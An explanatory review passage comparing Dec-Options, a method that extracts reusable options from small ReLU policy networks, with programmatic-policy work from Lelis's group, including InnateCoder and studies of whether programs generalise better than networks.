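The Dec-Options experiments are very small compared with current work on options. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 30 billion frames of NetHack, a complex dungeon game. The PPO curves for Four Rooms cover about 120,000 steps, or 250,000 times fewer. Henaff and colleagues put all the option policies, and the controller that chooses among them, into one network, which let them process experience about 35 times faster than earlier methods of this kind. Their agents did significantly better than agents without options. In most of their experiments, however, the researchers had to supply a reward function for each option in advance, whereas Dec-Options needs only the rewards of the source tasks. Each time the controller in Henaff and colleagues' method calls an option, it also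 chooses how long the option should run, from 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. This could avoid the wasted steps of fixed-length options like those of Dec-Options, but it adds more choices to explore at each decision.

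## How the method relates to policies written as programs

In one passage, Alikhasi and Lelis call their sub-policies "sub-programs". The name fits because a neural tree is equivalent to nested if-then-else statements. The code below shows the two-neuron network from the earlier example and one option made from it.

```
function POLICY(x1, x2):              # probability of action A
    if 2*x1 + x2 + 1 <= 0:            # first neuron inactive
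        if -2*x1 - x2 + 1 <= 0:       # second neuron inactive
            return sigmoid(1)
        else:
            return sigmoid(-2*x1 - x2 + 2)
    else:                             # first neuron active
        if -2*x1 - x2 + 1 <= 0:
            return sigmoid(-2*x1 - x2)
        else:
            return sigmoid(-4*x1 - 2*x2 + 1)

function SUB_POLICY(x1, x2):          # first neuron held inactive
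    if -2*x1 - x2 + 1 <= 0:
        return sigmoid(1)
    else:
        return sigmoid(-2*x1 - x2 + 2)

function OPTION():
    steps = 0
    while steps < 5:
        observe x1 and x2
        if SUB_POLICY(x1, x2) > 0.5: take action A
        else: take action B
        steps = steps + 1
```

SUB_POLICY copies the first inner if-statement and drops the test around it. OPTION runs that fragment in a loop of five steps. A new agent can call OPTION as a subroutine, just as it would take a primitive action.

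The code is short enough for a reader to work out what the option does. SUB_POLICY is the "always A" rule from the earlier example, so the option takes A five times, whatever the inputs.

### Where the likeness ends

The source networks in the experiments produce much longer code. A tree for six neurons has 63 tests and 64 leaves. On the 6×6 ComboGrid, each test is a weighted sum of more than 70 inputs (two for every cell, plus the recent actions), and almost every leaf needs three more such sums, one for each action. Fixing some of the neurons shortens the code, but the remaining sums are just as long. A person would write conditions that mean something on their own, such as `frontIsClear` in Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid.

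The sums can be interpreted. ComboGrid's inputs are all zeros and ones, and only one cell holds the agent, so someone could work out cell by cell when each test succeeds. Alikhasi and Lelis instead illustrate the options by showing the actions they produce in sample episodes.

The loop only counts steps, whereas a person might write "while the front is clear, move". The policy that calls the options is still a neural network. In MiniGrid it has three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so a reader could not easily tell why the agent calls an option at a given moment, even if every option were easy to understand.

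### The translation that came first

The decomposition grew out of a project that aimed to produce readable programs, and Alikhasi credits Spyros Orfanos's code as the basis for it. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis wanted a simpler way to obtain programmatic policies, which are written as programs in a small, purpose-built language. Searching for such a program is hard because a small change to its text can change its behaviour abruptly, so there is no smooth gradient to guide the search. Several earlier methods therefore trained a neural network first and then searched for a program that imitated it.

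Orfanos and Lelis showed that the imitation step is unnecessary if the language has only if-then-else statements and weighted sums. They used actor-critic training, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates future rewards. Only the actor becomes the program, so they kept it small and let the critic be large. They then translated the trained actor into an equivalent oblique tree.

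Their clearest example is Mountain Car, in which a car must back up one side of a valley to gain enough energy to climb the other. An actor with one hidden neuron became a single if-statement. The car's velocity outweighed the other terms, so Orfanos and Lelis could simplify the program by hand: if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise, accelerate right. The simplified program scored 92.2 on average and the original 92.8, where 90 counts as solving the task.

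But a program derived from one neuron is not always readable. Their program for balancing a pendulum also comes from a single hidden neuron, but its condition weighs three quantities against each other. Its branches apply a standard control formula with nine coefficients, and in one branch some of the coefficients change with the state.

Orfanos and Lelis also tested the translation on eight control problems, mostly simulated robots. With six-neuron actors, it did better than π-PRL, a method that trains decision trees directly, on five of the eight according to the averages in their results table, though they report six in the text. Larger actors often performed better but gave longer programs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, going from six neurons to 32 raised the average reward from about 7,700 to 11,400. A full tree for 32 neurons would have over four billion leaves. The agent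 used only about 2,000 of them in 100 episodes, and Orfanos and Lelis pruned the rest, but that still left a program few people would read.

Dec-Options keeps branches that the old agent never reached as candidate options, since they may still be useful in a new task. Orfanos and Lelis could discard such branches because they wanted a shorter program for the same task. Dec-Options also adds the loops that their translation could not produce, but it wraps them around the network's code rather than finding them inside it.

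### Readability as an aim

Lelis has long wanted machines to produce strategies that people can learn from. In *Levi Lelis*, a biography on the conference-talk site Underline, he says his long-term goal is systems that "augment people through teaching and collaboration". He suggests compiling readable strategies into manuals that teach people new ways to solve problems. According to Amii's *Levi Lelis*, his group also studies tasks in which algorithms help people solve problems.

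Dec-Options contributes little to this aim so far. Alikhasi and Lelis measured how quickly new agents learned but did not test whether anyone could understand an option or learn a strategy from it. Alikhasi leaves analysing what the sub-policies mean to future work, and expects that it could make the network's decisions easier to interpret.

The earlier project had a similar gap, since Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they did not evaluate interpretability, their main objective. Like others before them, they assumed that oblique trees are inherently interpretable. Their Mountain Car program supports that assumption, but their pendulum program counts against it.

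### Options that a language model writes

*InnateCoder*, a later system from Lelis's group, starts with readable code. Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) obtained its options from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data such as internet text. They gave the model a description of the task and the grammar of a small programming language, then asked it for complete policies. They requested 120 programs for MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game, and 100 for each Karel task.

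They did not expect the whole programs to play well, but hoped that some of their parts would be useful. They cut each program at the nodes of its syntax tree, which records how its statements fit together. For example, "if b then c₁ c₂" yields the whole statement, the condition b, c₁, c₂, and the sequence c₁ c₂. They drop the condition because it cannot choose an action on its own. They then run the rest on several hundred game states and keep one piece from each group that chooses the same actions in all of them. Dec-Options also has to deal with such duplicates.

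InnateCoder instead uses its options to build a new program. It starts with a random program and makes 1,000 variants by replacing parts of it, usually with options and sometimes with random code. It keeps the best variant and repeats until no variant improves on the current program, then starts again from another random program. The resulting policy is entirely a program, with no neural network choosing which option to call.

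InnateCoder can also benefit from far more options than Dec-Options can, because its options only influence which programs the search tries. In Dec-Options, each added option gives the new agent another choice at every decision, so a large set would soon do more harm than good. On one MicroRTS map, Moraes and colleagues found that InnateCoder did better with 5,000 options than with 1,400 or fewer, and about as well with 7,000 or 30,000 as with 5,000.

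They tested the resulting programs against the winners of the three previous MicroRTS competitions, counting a draw as half a win. COAC and Mayari were written by people, while RAISocketAI is a neural agent whose training used more computation. InnateCoder's average win rate was 53.75% with options from GPT-4o, 57.32% with options from Llama 3.1, and 63.15% with options from both. The combined set did best against COAC and RAISocketAI, but won only 46.39% against Mayari, less than with either model's options alone. InnateCoder trains against programs in its own language, and the three winners aren't limited to that language, so better training results may not carry over to every opponent.

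The best complete program from the foundation model did poorly in every task, which supports the idea that parts of the programs are more useful than the complete programs. But the models used, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and current models might write much stronger complete programs.

Dec-Options has no test with untrained networks, but Moraes and colleagues ran a comparable control for programs. They generated the same number of programs at random from the grammar, cut them up in the same way, and used the parts as options. In MicroRTS, the search did worse with these options than with none. In Karel, they helped on two tasks, probably because the random generator used hand-tuned probabilities. So in MicroRTS, at least, the benefit came partly from the foundation model, not only from cutting up programs and searching.

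The two methods have different requirements and leave different things for a person to read:

| | Dec-Options | InnateCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the options | small networks trained on related tasks | programs that a foundation model writes |
| What people must supply | related source tasks | a task description and a suitable programming language |
| Experience needed before the new task | full training on every source task | none |
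| Form of an option | weighted sums in a counted loop | commands and conditions with names |
| Form of the final policy | a neural network that calls options | a program |

InnateCoder's options are easier to read largely because people designed the language they are written in. The MicroRTS language has specialised functions for the game, so it contains much of the human knowledge before the foundation model writes anything. Dec-Options needs no such language, which is an advantage in tasks where nobody knows what the right commands would be. Moraes and colleagues measured win rates and returns, so they also did not measure how well people understand the programs.

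### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Researchers often argue for programs because they are readable and seem to cope better with situations unlike those in training. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Lelis's group (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) revisited four earlier papers, trained the competing networks differently, and found that the evidence for the second advantage was weaker than it looked.

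One test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator where programs had finished laps on new tracks while networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained 30 networks on an easy track. Only 13 learned to complete it, but 10 of those also completed one new track and 9 completed another. On a harder track, 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, and all 4 then completed both new tracks.

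Slower driving cannot be the whole explanation. On the easy track, the programs took 61 seconds per lap and the cautious networks took 77, yet the programs also finished both new tracks in all three runs.

In Karel, earlier networks had failed when moved from grids of at most 12×12 cells to grids of 100×100. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only what the programs could observe, which was the cells around the agent, plus the agent's last action. Without the last action, an agent on a staircase could not tell whether it was going up or down. The network got a perfect score on the large grids in four of five tasks, and did much better than the programs on two of them. In the fifth, its score fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one, where the programs scored zero.

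This result may help explain why Dec-Options could transfer skills to larger grids in MiniGrid, where the agent sees only a small patch of the grid. But the options made from complete policies used the same narrow view and still fell short in Four Rooms 3, so the view alone was not enough.

Evidence from a parking task was mixed. The networks' success rate fell from 86% on the training cases to 18% on the harder test cases, while the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. Two of 30 programs solved every test case, but no network did.

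Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for tasks where programs have a real advantage, such as those that need an organised memory. They propose a maze with so few walls that following a wall does not lead to the exit. A network with memory scored about 0.1 on it, even at the training size. A system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites Python code produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores nearby cells before more distant ones, and solved mazes of both sizes. They point out, however, that this algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, so the comparison favours the program. The comparison also uses only one run of the program-writing system.

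They still regard programs as easier to combine and reuse than networks, but cite Dec-Options as work that may narrow the difference. They also call programs "intuitively" more interpretable, but again did not test this with people.

### Later work on decomposition

Alikhasi names convolutional networks, which process images, and LSTMs, which have a memory, as the next candidates for decomposition. Convolutional networks often use ReLU neurons, so the main obstacle to decomposing them is the number of sub-policies. Standard LSTMs pose a further problem because their smooth functions do not divide into two straight pieces, so the method does not apply to them directly.

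Masks, which pick out part of a network, might help search larger networks, because a training algorithm can adjust a mask gradually without listing every possibility. Alikhasi and Lelis point out that earlier work used masks to learn policies, not options. A mask that marked each neuron as active, inactive or free would describe exactly one of their sub-policies.

Lelis's group does not appear to have published a method that extracts options from larger or recurrent networks, with masks or otherwise. None of the ten titles in ML Anthology's list *Lelis, Levi*, which runs to 2026, describes one. The list is incomplete, however; it omits InnateCoder, for example. Its later titles are about program synthesis and search with learned subgoals.
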